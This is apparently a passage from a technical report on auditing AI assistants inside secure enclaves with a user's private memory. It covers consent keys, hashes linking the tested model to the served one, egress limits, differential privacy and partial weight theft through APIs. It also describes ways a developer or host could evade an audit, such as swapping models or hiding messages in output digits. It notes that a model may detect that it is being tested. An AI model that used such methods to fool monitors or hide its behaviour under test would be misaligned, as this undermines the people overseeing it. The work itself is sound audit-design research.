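The woman can agree to a test of her own notes, but her sister cannot agree if she has never heard of it. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that encrypted messaging rests on the assumption that a conversation is private to the people in it. An assistant that searches messages adds an outsider to the conversation, even if its operator cannot read them. This affects more than a few names, because other people may have written most of the text in a mailbox or group chat.

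The enclave could replace names in the user's memory with invented ones before the model reads it. The model would still see the passages about debt or illness, which seem to matter most to the result. The auditor could check the effect of the substitution by running some prompts on both versions inside the enclave, but this would still use the original names. The substitution protects third parties only partly, because a friend might recognise herself in a story without her name.

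A better precaution is to ensure that no person reads the snapshot and that the released figures describe no individual message. The sister would then face less risk than if an auditor received the mailbox, although she would still have had no say. The woman could also leave out whole conversations, but the assistant being tested would then know less than her own does.

Per-user adapted weights raise a question of ownership, because the developer's training method and the woman's conversations both went into them. The program could require permission from both. Someone encrypts the adapter with a key K, and the developer and user each hold a share:

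K = K_D ⊕ K_U

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. If K_U is random, neither share reveals anything about K without the other, and the enclave can decrypt the adapter only when it has both. This would give the woman real control if an enclave had trained the adapter and never released K. If the developer trained it on ordinary servers, the developer has probably already seen it unencrypted, and her share controls only the copy in the test.

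If the woman has both notes and an adapter, the auditor would have to test the model with neither, with each alone, and with both. Otherwise, the auditor might mistake a change caused by the adapter for an effect of the notes.

### Who may read the answers?

Auditors normally find automatic graders' mistakes by reading transcripts, but in a joint test the transcripts could contain private details. Banks have raised the same problem with Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes months of work with an industry group on who holds the data and the keys, what automatic review can access, and when, if ever, a person may read the data. A plan for a joint test should settle the same points before anyone releases a key.

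The auditor could do most of the checking with notes about invented people. Human graders would read answers based on these notes and compare their verdicts with the automatic grader's, as Guo and colleagues did with their judge. If the two agreed well enough, the automatic grader would mark the answers based on real notes without human review. However, real notes are messier than invented ones, so the grader might fail on the answers that no person has checked.

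A person could read a small sample to reduce this risk. Businesses want that reader to be "one of their own", according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Here, the reader would be the woman herself or someone she trusts, but that person would see the auditor's secret prompts and perhaps dangerous instructions. Reading an assistant's worst replies to questions about suicide could also distress someone who has recently been depressed.

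It would be safer for her to choose an independent clinician or privacy specialist, who would read the sample under a duty of confidence and report only whether the grader was right. The auditor could leave prompts on weapons out of the sample. Using such a reader brings back a trusted intermediary, but one who would see perhaps twenty answers and never receive the weights or the full notes. If the developer disputed a verdict, asking a second question inside the enclave, as in the auditor-in-a-box design, might resolve the dispute without another reader.

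### Consent as control of a key

A signed consent form does not physically stop anyone from using the data for something else. But if the only usable key to the snapshot is on the woman's phone, the test cannot start without her. The phone can also limit her consent by releasing the key only to an enclave with the approved measurement, for one snapshot and before a certain date. If the auditor later wanted to add fifty prompts about debt, the Plan would change, and she would have to give her consent again on the phone.

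The user has the most control before her phone releases the key. If she changes her mind before that, the phone keeps the key and nobody else can read the encrypted snapshot.

A user cannot take back a key that the enclave already has, but the program could require her to keep renewing her permission. Every ten minutes it would check with her phone whether to continue, and it would erase her notes if she refused or no answer came. Blocking her refusal would therefore end the test too. The host might delay the erasure by pausing the machine, but it still should not be able to read the notes. The test would also end if her phone's battery died, so she might prefer to let a consumer group answer for her.

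Once the results are out, a user can withdraw from future tests but not from the published figure. If that figure is an average over a thousand volunteers, the auditor could recalculate it without her, provided the enclave has kept the individual results. But this means deleting them later, and anyone who saw both averages might be able to work out her result. The consent screen should therefore show a deadline for withdrawal, after which the program combines the results and erases the individual ones.

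A user who withholds her key always keeps her notes out of the auditor's test, but she keeps them from the developer only if the developer doesn't already have them. With an ordinary ChatGPT account, OpenAI already does.

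## Are the weights and memory under test the ones in use?

Suppose the test of the woman's assistant finds that her notes raise the share of harmful answers by eight percentage points. The attestation proves that the enclave ran the agreed program on files with certain hashes. It doesn't prove that the service will use the same weights to answer her that evening, or that the snapshot held everything the service stores about her. A dishonest developer could submit a cautious model for the test and serve a different one, or leave out a profile that she has never seen. An engineer could cause the same problem by uploading last month's model by mistake.

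### One hash for the test and the service

A developer can commit to its weights without showing them. It computes h = H(W), where W is the weights file and H is the hash function, and publishes h in a transparency log. The test enclave hashes the weights it receives and signs h together with the result. The developer serves customers from enclaves that also hash the weights as they load, and a customer's phone sends data only to a server whose attestation report contains h. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash, so the model that answers the customer must be the one the auditor tested.

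Evidence of which model is being served is harder to get, because an ordinary API returns an answer without showing which model produced it. Some companies have built part of what is needed. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that answers requests in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU. In this service, the customer's software compares the enclave's measurements with an approved policy before encrypting a request. If such a policy also listed the hash of a tested model, the customer could link the served model to the test.

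Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that outsiders can't compute the expected hash of a secret file, so they learn little from a match. They learn more if a test result is attached to the hash. For secret code, Imamura combines automatic checks inside an enclave, such as fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected inputs to make it fail), with Hugenroth and colleagues' method of compiling there. Signed statements from both steps include the same source hash, which links the test results to the compiled program.

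### A prototype of the chain

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge, worked out the sequence from test to customer. It has three steps:

1. In the preparation step, which is optional, an enclave receives the developer's encrypted model M and makes a quantised version, Mq, which stores each weight in fewer bits. It returns Mq to the developer and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes.
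2. In the audit step, a new enclave receives Mq from the developer and the test code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, publishes one overall result with the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
3. In the inference step, a third enclave downloads the earlier statements from a public transparency log. It loads the developer's model and stops if the hash doesn't match. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signed record of the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

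A user who got a harmful answer could take that record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something, and the developer couldn't claim that a different model had written the answer.

Schnabl and colleagues describe a signature that ties the result to the model and the test, but in their printed pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. This is probably a mistake, but copying it literally would let a dishonest host publish a better score under a genuine signature. They also leave protection against replayed messages out of their printed protocols, and say that a real system would need it.

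The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own technology, which meant running the model on a CPU without a GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters, reduced to four bits per weight to save memory. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the runs on two ordinary CPU set-ups and an ordinary GPU.

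| Set-up | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 4 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 4 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 4 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 16 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of a processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure compares the enclave with the ordinary four-core machine. Most of that gap comes from the enclave machine's hourly rental price, which was twice as high, since the enclave was only about 10% slower. The second figure compares the ordinary processor ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12), and neither used an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but the two aren't directly comparable because the GPU ran the model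 at 16 bits and without confidential mode. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

The scores were close enough to show that the method works. In the enclave, 2.4% of replies were toxic, compared with 2.6% on the GPU, a difference of one reply in 500. The prototype would be too small for the woman's test. It skipped any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens (8,192 for summaries), and eight months of chats would probably exceed that.

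The design also rules out lasting memory inside the enclave. One of its six security goals is statelessness, so every session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. This prevents traces of one user's prompts from reaching another user. An assistant with memory could still meet this goal if the user's phone sent the relevant notes with each request, but the signed record would then also have to include a hash of those notes.

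Amazon made the enclave technology and ran the host, so the parties had to trust one company for both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers and letting each reader decide which report to believe. This helps protect against a false result but makes theft easier, because a flaw in any enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

### Reusing the stages

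A joint test with a user's memory would involve more parties and files than the Cambridge design allows for, so engineers would have to work out again who must verify what. *Cove*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to avoid this rework by treating each attested computation as a building block. One block might quantise a model and another might run a benchmark. Each block signs its inputs and outputs, so a later block can accept an earlier block's output without repeating that block's checks.

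*Cove* applies the blocks to three kinds of audit. The simplest is capability-attested inference, in which users get a model's answers and proof of how it scored. The others are confidential benchmarks and a two-sided version in which two parties verify the capabilities of each other's models. The open-source implementation runs on Intel TDX, and its demonstration covers the benchmark. *Cove* doesn't include a block that prepares the snapshot for a memory test, but one could be added, and the benchmark block would then accept the snapshot by its hash.

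A chain of blocks is also no more secure than the platform they share. *Cove* uses dstack, open-source software that runs ordinary application packages in confidential virtual machines and lets outsiders rebuild its operating system. zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, a security audit of the platform, reported that the firmware build still trusted the host's virtual machine manager. It also found that production images included the QEMU guest agent, a program that hosts normally use to send commands to a virtual machine. The developers may have fixed both problems since, but a party to a joint test would want to check. zkSecurity also left several other components unreviewed.

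### What breaks the match

Developers update commercial assistants often, and every change to the weights changes the hash. If a developer released a new version every two weeks, a 20-day test of the kind Charnock and colleagues recommend would end after the tested version had been replaced. The auditor could run a short automatic test on each new hash and save the 20-day test for major releases. Customers' phones could keep accepting the last tested version for a while, though this would delay security fixes.

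Quantised variants cause a similar problem, since a developer may serve the same model at different precisions to save money. The preparation step in *Attestable Audits* proves that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike. When Schnabl and colleagues compared versions at two, four and eight bits, they found 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, so the overall rate barely changed. But the result of the joint test depended on 28 of 200 pairs of answers, and rounding the weights might change some of those. It is safer to test every version that customers get.

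Many services also route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, so one product name can cover several models, each with its own hash. The auditor would have to test each model, and the router too, because the woman's notes might change which model gets her question.

*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines Venice, a live service with this kind of chain. A request goes to a gateway enclave, then to a router, then to a GPU machine, and the gateway checks the next machine's attestation before forwarding the prompt. Bednar, who wrote software that connects to Venice, verified the chain as far as the second hop. But the gateway assembled its code each time it started, partly from files saved earlier, instead of running a fixed program with a measured hash. A customer could therefore verify that the enclave was genuine without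 knowing exactly what code it was running.

A developer can change an assistant's behaviour without altering the weights, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), loosening a safety filter or raising a setting that makes answers more random. A test would overstate the harm customers face if it left out a filter that runs on a separate server outside the enclave, and would understate it if it used a stricter filter than the real one. Gloria Z argues that every flag and launch option that affects the answers must be part of the measurement. She also warns that if the software hashes the weights too early in loading, or doesn't fix the order of the values, someone could prepare two quite different models with the same hash.

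The remedy is to commit to the whole product. The developer could publish separate hashes for the weights, serving code, system prompt, filters and settings, and a combined one:

h_all = H(h_weights ‖ h_code ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_filters ‖ h_settings)

The phone would check the combined hash, and the separate hashes would show which part had changed after an update. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the enclave hashes the weights once at startup and signs the inputs and outputs of each computation. The owner of a private input, such as a system prompt or a database, publishes a commitment to it, and anyone can compare the commitment with the signed hash.

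### Is the memory genuine and complete?

A database of notes about one user is also a private input, so the service could commit to it in the same way. The commitment should include a random number, because otherwise someone who suspected that a short note read "takes antidepressants" could hash that guess and compare the result with the commitment. But a commitment only fixes the contents, and whether they were right to begin with depends on who made the copy.

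The simplest source is the service itself, which could export a snapshot of her memory, date it and sign it. Any later edit by the user, the host or the auditor would break the signature. But the service could leave things out before signing, and nobody else could tell. Doing this would be a little harder if the service signed the snapshot before it knew which user or topic the auditor had chosen, because it would have less idea of what to remove. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for auditing private files in an enclave, similarly starts the audit record from a hash of the files, so a company that wants to plant misleading text has to do it before the questions begin.

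Alternatively, the woman's phone could keep its own copy of every note as the service saves it, so she would notice if the service later dropped one. But she could edit the copy herself, perhaps only to keep her depression out of the test. The copy would also lack anything the service had never shown her, such as a profile it had inferred from her chats.

A third possibility is to keep the memory inside an attested service at all times. As with the logs in the auditor-in-a-box design, only the measured program could decrypt the notes, and the test would run on them inside the service. This would give the best evidence, because the auditor can read the program and see everything it stores. However, the host could still replace the current encrypted file with last month's, which would also decrypt correctly. The private clouds described earlier don't keep memory between sessions, so this is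 still only an idea.

| What went wrong | Signed snapshot from the service | Copy on the user's phone | Memory inside an attested service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the file after export | Detected | Not detected if she edited it | No export to edit |
| The service left out a note she had seen | Not detected | Detected | Prevented by the measured program |
| The service left out a profile she had never seen | Not detected | Not detected | Prevented only if the profile is in the enclave |
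| The host supplied an old version | Detected from the signed date | Detected if her copy is current | Not detected without an outside record of the latest version |

A combination of the first two would cover most of these cases. Each time the service added an entry eₙ to her memory, it would calculate

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ H(eₙ))

and send her phone a signed copy of cₙ. This works like the running hash of an enclave's startup. If the snapshot had 240 entries and the service had removed the fortieth, the final value wouldn't match the one on her phone. A deletion she had asked for would become a new entry, and the service could erase the text of the old note while keeping its hash. The chain would also show how far the test had gone out of date. If her memory had grown to 265 entries by the time of the report, everyone could see that the auditor had tested the first 240. The phone would need to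 store only the latest value, and could use it to catch an old file in an attested service too.

A profile that the service never entered in the chain would still go undetected. To look for one, the auditor could replay an ordinary conversation. If the woman's assistant already ran in an enclave that signed a hash of the full text given to the model, her phone would have that hash for a question she asked on Tuesday. The test program would rebuild the text from the snapshot, using Tuesday's date and settings, and compare its hash with the one on her phone. A mismatch would mean that something in the snapshot was missing or different. This would work only if the software chose the same notes every time, and nobody seems to have tried it.

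A reader of *Auditor in a box* objected that parties can too easily tamper with the data they submit, and suggested letting the enclave query the data centre directly. For user memory, the test program would fetch the woman's records from the live database instead of accepting a prepared file. That would stop a crude substitution, but the developer also controls what the database returns.

### Proving that nothing ran elsewhere

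*Auditor in a box* distinguishes positive commitments, which show that something happened, from negative commitments, which show that something did not happen anywhere. For example, a positive commitment might show that a given model took a given test, and a negative one that no customer got an untested model. Enclaves are good at positive commitments. Negative ones are harder because, as Gloria Z explains, the host of a perfectly attested enclave can start a second one with another model on the same machine, and neither enclave can detect the other.

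The woman can avoid most of this difficulty for the weights. If her phone refuses every server that lacks the hash of the tested weights, each of her conversations has its own proof that those weights were used, and she doesn't need to know what else is running in the data centre. The developer could still serve different weights to people who use a web browser or an app that doesn't check the hash, so an auditor couldn't extend the result to all customers.

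A user's phone can verify which memory notes went into an answer, but no check on the enclave can rule out that the company has another file about her.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) discusses the same asymmetry between states, where it is much easier to prove that a capability exists than that it doesn't. It describes three partial answers. Inspectors start from what a party has declared, look separately for omissions, and account for inputs whose supply is known and limited, such as computing power. The more computing power the declared work accounts for, the less is left for hidden work.

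Even a small amount of unaccounted computing power can still matter. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could do about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, enough to reach the strict training limit in one proposed treaty. Those 100 GPUs could also serve an untested model to many customers. Accounting for computing power does little to reveal hidden memory, because a written profile of one person takes up a few kilobytes and requires almost no computing.

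Random checks can discourage secret substitution. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes passing all of a data centre's traffic through a device that records commitments to it. The operator must later show, for outputs chosen at random, that an approved computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains why sampling can be enough. A party that must never be caught has to succeed every time, while the inspector needs to catch it only once. If a developer used an untested model for a share f of its answers, and the auditor could recognise a substitution in any answer checked, then n random checks would catch at least one with probability

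1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the developer switched models for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would give the auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one switch. For the same chance when only one answer in a million is switched, the auditor would need about three million checks. Random sampling therefore suits a broad substitution but is nearly useless against one aimed at a particular user, which that user's own phone is better placed to detect. A failed check would also need investigation, because a hardware error can cause a mismatch.

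Special hardware could go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can enforce rules, such as running a model only with approved safeguards. Nobody has built this at scale. Even if someone did, a claim that something never happened would apply only to a particular set of devices, and a developer could own others.

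For these reasons, *Auditor in a box* relies on people as well as machines. An independent evaluator would spend time inside the company with access to its data and part of its code, work out which questions matter, and turn them into automatic checks that run in the enclave. Each check might release a single bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real product and to look for new questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set a precedent by placing a tester inside Anthropic.

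In the woman's case, a visiting auditor could follow one live request from a volunteer's phone to the answer and compare every hash along the way with the public log. The auditor could also search the company's databases for the volunteer's account number and ask about any store missing from the snapshot. If the auditor visited every three months and the company released a new model every two weeks, about six versions would be released and replaced between visits. The log would preserve their hashes, so the auditor could at least ask which had been tested.

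The company could remove hidden user data before a visit it knew about, and an auditor might never find a file stored under a different account number. Unannounced visits would make concealment riskier, as would protecting employees who report it. But visits also give an outsider the kind of access the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. The auditor could search for data from consenting volunteers, or from staff accounts with invented histories, to look for hidden stores without opening anyone else's records.

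## What do the results give away?

Even if the auditor has tested the right weights on a complete snapshot of the woman's notes, a result still has to leave the enclave. Encryption protects the calculation, but it doesn't protect what the parties have agreed to release.

An enclave's egress is everything allowed to leave it, including results, logs and error messages. Egress from a joint test could reveal the weights to the auditor, the woman's memory to the auditor or the developer, and the test questions to the developer. These leaks need different limits, because copying a large model takes a great many bytes, while learning that somebody is ill takes almost none. The possible outputs of the illustrative test, which runs each of 200 prompts with and without her memory, compare roughly as follows.

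| What leaves | Size | What it reveals about the weights | About her notes | About the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference made by memory, in whole percentage points | 1 byte | Almost nothing | Whether they affect the assistant's safety | Almost nothing from one run |
| Verdicts on all 400 answers | 50 bytes | Very little | Subjects she has probably written about | Which numbered questions the model fails |
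| Text of the answers | 1 MB | Material for training an imitation | Any detail an answer repeats | The subject of most questions |
| Activations from one layer, 1,000 tokens per answer | 6.6 GB | The model's width, perhaps some weights | Possibly the notes themselves | Possibly the questions themselves |

### Looking inside without taking the weights

Some auditors will need more than a verdict. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to be able to use white-box methods such as steering, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview have already used such methods. They depend on signals from inside the model, which contain much more data than a verdict and are much more closely tied to the developer's secrets.

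Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank that worked with Tinfoil, has helped develop a way to release some of these signals. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discussed levels of access, limits on how fast data may leave, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to protect individuals. They kept to general terms and were unsure whether enclaves could hold models with billions of parameters.

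*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a "glass-box" architecture with three parts. Confidential computing protects the model. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the auditor standard ways to request internal signals without seeing the raw weights. A governed egress pipeline limits how much an auditor could extract. This access is intended for problems that black-box tests cannot reliably find, such as abilities a model is suppressing or hazardous knowledge its developer failed to remove.

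Pour Demain's version allows four kinds of internal analysis, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*:

- **Activation capture** copies the numbers that a layer computes for each token.
- **Representation steering** changes those numbers while the model runs, so that the auditor can see how the answers change.
- **Expert-routing analysis** records which of its specialised parts, called experts, the model uses for each token.
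- **Input gradients** show how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output.

An input gradient might show which of the woman's notes led the model to give a harmful answer instead of refusing. The auditor would want to know this, but could hardly report it without disclosing what the note was about.

The workshop paper also describes three deployment topologies, which distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible will take part. In a joint test, control over what leaves the enclave would matter most. A developer with sole control could read whatever the auditor took out, including clues to the test, and an auditor with sole control could take out more than the developer had agreed to. An attested egress program approved by all parties would avoid both problems wherever the machine was, although a host could still block the release.

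Pour Demain has demonstrated part of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in a confidential machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that attaches small pieces of Python code, called hooks, to copy out the activations as each layer runs. The hooks worked inside the enclave, which answers Tlaie and Farrell's doubt about size, though the model ran more slowly. Pour Demain also demonstrated its layer of access controls.

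The demonstration did not put any secret weights at risk, because SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download and use it. McCann-Sayles and Verma also work for Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used. The H200 is a Hopper GPU, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted, which would matter more if the prompt contained a real user's notes. According to the workshop paper, the confidential computing is ready for production, but engineers still have to build and validate the instrumentation layer. Nobody seems to have published a test of the egress limits against an auditor trying to get round them.

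### How many bytes does a thief need?

A layer 8,192 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, produces about 16 KB of activations per token, or 16 MB for 1,000 tokens. GLM-5.1's weights, at one byte each, take up 744 GB, about as much as 45,000 recordings of one such layer over 1,000 tokens. If an auditor recorded every layer of an 80-layer model, the activations from about 570 passages of 1,000 tokens would total 744 GB.

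A limit of 1 GB a day would let out at most 20 GB during a 20-day test, less than 3% of the size of the weights. A thief could not get a full copy out within that limit without first compressing the weights to a small fraction of their size. The limit therefore protects well against theft of the full weights, but an auditor could still learn a good deal from the output it allows.

Researchers showed in 2024 that an ordinary API could reveal part of a language model's weights. At its last step, the model multiplies an internal vector of width h by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every possible next token a score. The resulting vector may contain 100,000 scores, but they all come from the same h numbers, so at most h such vectors can be linearly independent. An attacker who collects more than h of them can count the independent ones, which reveals h, and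 then calculate the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost under $2,000. The API returned only a few probabilities at a time, so they raised the scores of chosen tokens to make the API return those tokens' probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and OpenAI stopped returning probabilities that reflected these adjustments. An audit interface that returned full scores would make this attack possible again.

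The final matrix is a small part of a large model. With a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it has about 819 million numbers, roughly 0.1% of 744 billion. Activations could expose other parts. If the interface released both the numbers entering a matrix W and the numbers leaving it, the auditor would have pairs x and y for which

y = Wx

and 8,192 independent pairs would be enough to solve for W. The pairs would take up about 268 MB and the stolen matrix 134 MB. This simple method would not work on activations recorded only between whole layers, because each layer combines several matrices with other kinds of calculation. So the developer should care about where the auditor may record as well as how much.

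Very little data can reveal some of a developer's secrets. The length of a single activation vector reveals the model's width. If a model used 8 of 256 experts in each layer, the routing record would need only 8 bytes per token and layer, about one two-thousandth of the size of the activations, but would gradually reveal how many experts there were and how the model divided work among them. McCann-Sayles and Verma warn that even the size of the weights or the serving code can be highly sensitive. Text can also be valuable, since a limit of 100 MB would let out about 17 million words, which a competitor could use to train a smaller model to imitate the one under test.

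The auditor can avoid most of this by doing the analysis inside the enclave. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, might estimate whether the model has detected that it is being tested. The activations in the table come to 6.6 GB, but two-byte scores for the 400 answers total 800 bytes. The woman needs this reduction even more than the developer does, because someone might be able to reconstruct her notes from the activations. The auditor could explore freely with invented notes, choose a probe, and then run only that probe on her notes.

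### Rules at the exit

Hidden inference code could hide a message in an agreed output. Computers often store a result as a 64-bit number, and the code could change the last 40 bits without altering the first three digits. A 20-word test question takes up about 960 bits, so 24 such numbers could carry it to the developer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fitting whole data centres with a "Secure Gateway Device", which removes the freedom to hide messages in outgoing data. In a joint test, the egress program could do something similar by rounding all figures to whole numbers and writing them in a fixed order and format. Code from the developer or the auditor should never write directly to the output.

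Error messages need the same treatment. When a program crashes, it often prints the data it was working on, which here might be a note or a test question. The developer's engineers would want that message to help them fix the fault. They would learn less from a short list of numbered error codes, but they could reproduce most faults with invented notes and public questions.

*INTCC* (2026), a confidential computing framework that lets people keep giving commands after launch, automatically tracks sensitive data by labelling it. A result can leave only through an approved declassification function. In a joint test, the labels could be "weights", "notes" and "test". Anything calculated from labelled data would inherit all its labels, so a harmful answer written with the woman's memory would carry all three. A declassification function might average the results of a thousand users, round the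 average and remove the labels. The owner of each secret would have to approve that function beforehand.

*INTCC* also produces a cryptographic proof that the commands followed the rules, without revealing the commands. An auditor could use this to investigate an unexpected result without revealing the line of inquiry to the developer. But if the rules permit a harmful disclosure, it could still happen and the proof would still be valid.

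### When one bit is too much

The 744 GB of weights contain about six trillion bits, and copying them at one bit a second would take nearly 190,000 years, so a developer has little reason to worry about a program that releases a single yes or no.

One bit could disclose the woman's diagnosis. If the auditor asked whether her notes mentioned antidepressants, a yes or no would fit well within any sensible size limit. The Plan could forbid such direct questions, but a question about safety might reveal the same thing. For instance, the auditor might ask whether her memory had changed any of the answers about mixing medicines with alcohol. A yes would make it much more likely that she took medication, though it would not prove it.

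Guo and colleagues found a link between the theme of a user's chats and the theme of the harmful answers, which makes this more of a problem. If the woman's memory had a large effect on prompts about self-harm and debt and little effect elsewhere, a reader of the results could guess what she had been writing about. The auditor needs a breakdown by subject to understand the risk, but that breakdown is also a rough profile of her.

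Reporting only on groups is an obvious precaution, but it can still reveal something about individuals. The demonstration with the imaginary developer OpenBrain set a minimum group size of three. If the program had reported that notes about depression affected all three members of a group, it would have disclosed something about each of them. A larger minimum makes this less likely, but someone could still compare two reports. If memory made the assistant less safe for 412 of 1,000 volunteers, and for 411 of the 999 who remained after the woman withdrew, she must have been one of the 412.

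A dishonest developer could also fill the group with invented users, because the program cannot easily check which volunteers are real. If the developer knew the results for 999 of the 1,000 accounts, it could subtract them from the total to find hers, even though the report would satisfy any minimum group size up to 1,000.

### Adding noise on purpose

Differential privacy deals with such attacks by limiting how much any one person's data can change what others see. Let A and B be two sets of data that differ only in one person's entry, let M be the program, and let S be any set of possible results. The program meets the definition if

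P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S)

for every such A, B and S. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the results would not depend on anyone's data and would be useless. At ε = 1, changing one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. This holds even if the developer knows everything about the other 999 people.

The simplest way to meet the definition is randomised response, which comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose the program asks whether the woman's memory raised the share of harmful answers by more than five points. At ε = 1 it reports the true answer with probability

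e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73

and the opposite with probability 0.27. The first number is 2.7 times the second, as the definition requires. If 10% of users have notes with this effect, a reported yes should raise an outsider's estimate for her from 10% to about 23%. She can still plausibly say that the answer was false.

The noise largely cancels out over a big group. If the true answer were yes for 400 of 1,000 users, the program would report about 454 yeses on average:

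400 × 0.731 + 600 × 0.269 ≈ 454

The auditor knows how often the program reports a false answer, and can use that rate to estimate how many true answers were yes. If all 1,000 true answers were no, the program would still report about 269 yeses. Subtracting 269 from the 454 reported yeses and dividing by 0.462, the difference between the two probabilities, gives about 400 again. The estimate would usually fall within 60 of the true number.

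An enclave can produce a much more accurate count, because it has access to all the true answers and can add noise only once, to the total. One person can change the count by at most 1. At ε = 1, the program therefore adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which lies between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. The auditor would usually get a figure between about 397 and 403, instead of one between 340 and 460. Without an enclave, this accuracy would require somebody to hold all the individual results. The program must generate the noise from random numbers that the host and developer cannot predict, or they could subtract the noise.

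With a thousand volunteers, protecting privacy would also make the reported average effect only slightly less accurate. Each person's difference must lie between −100 and 100 percentage points, so changing one person's data can move the average by at most 0.2 points. With the noise added, the reported average would be within 0.6 points of the exact one about 95% of the time, which is tolerable if the average is 8 points.

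The same calculation doesn't give a useful result for the woman alone. Her result could change by up to 200 points, so the noise would have a scale of 200, far larger than an effect of 8. A yes-or-no answer released by randomised response would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Any differentially private method would have this problem, because a finding about her has to depend heavily on her data, and differential privacy prevents outsiders from seeing a result that does. A larger ε makes the finding more accurate only by revealing more about her.

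The program could avoid the conflict by sending her exact result only to her. It would encrypt the figure for her phone, add her data to the noisy total for the thousand volunteers, and give the auditor only that total. She could show her own result to a doctor or a regulator. The total is enough for an auditor who wants to know how an assistant treats its users in general. An auditor investigating a complaint about one person's assistant needs that person's result, and should ask for her consent to disclose it instead of presenting it as anonymous.

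Her sister would have weaker protection. The guarantee at ε = 1 applies to one volunteer's data, but ten relatives and friends who took part might all have written about the sister. The bound for all ten is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which guarantees her practically nothing. The program could treat a family or group chat as one participant, but someone would first have to identify its members.

### When the questions add up

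Repeated questions weaken this protection. If the program drew fresh noise each time, the auditor could ask it the same yes-or-no question 25 times and take the more common answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. The program could stop this simple attack by storing its first noisy answer and returning it every time, but a slightly reworded question would need a new answer.

The usual remedy is a privacy budget. The values of ε add up, so twenty counts at ε = 1 use up a total of 20, and the factor in the definition grows to about 485 million. To stay within a total of 1, the program would have to run each count at ε = 0.05. Each would then usually be within 60 of the truth instead of 3. The auditor therefore has to choose between a few accurate answers and many vague ones, and should ideally choose before seeing the first result. (More refined ways of adding up the losses allow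 somewhat more accuracy, at the price of a slightly weaker guarantee.)

The system has to keep track of how much of the budget is left. An enclave that kept the total only in memory would lose it on restarting, and if the enclave saved the total in an encrypted file, the host could restore an old copy from before the budget was used. The woman's phone could instead keep the count and stop releasing her key once the budget was gone. All auditors have to share the same budget, because otherwise two of them could each use a full allowance and compare their answers. The developer's key service could likewise keep the running total of bytes, so that a thief could not reset it by starting again each day.

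### What a score teaches the developer

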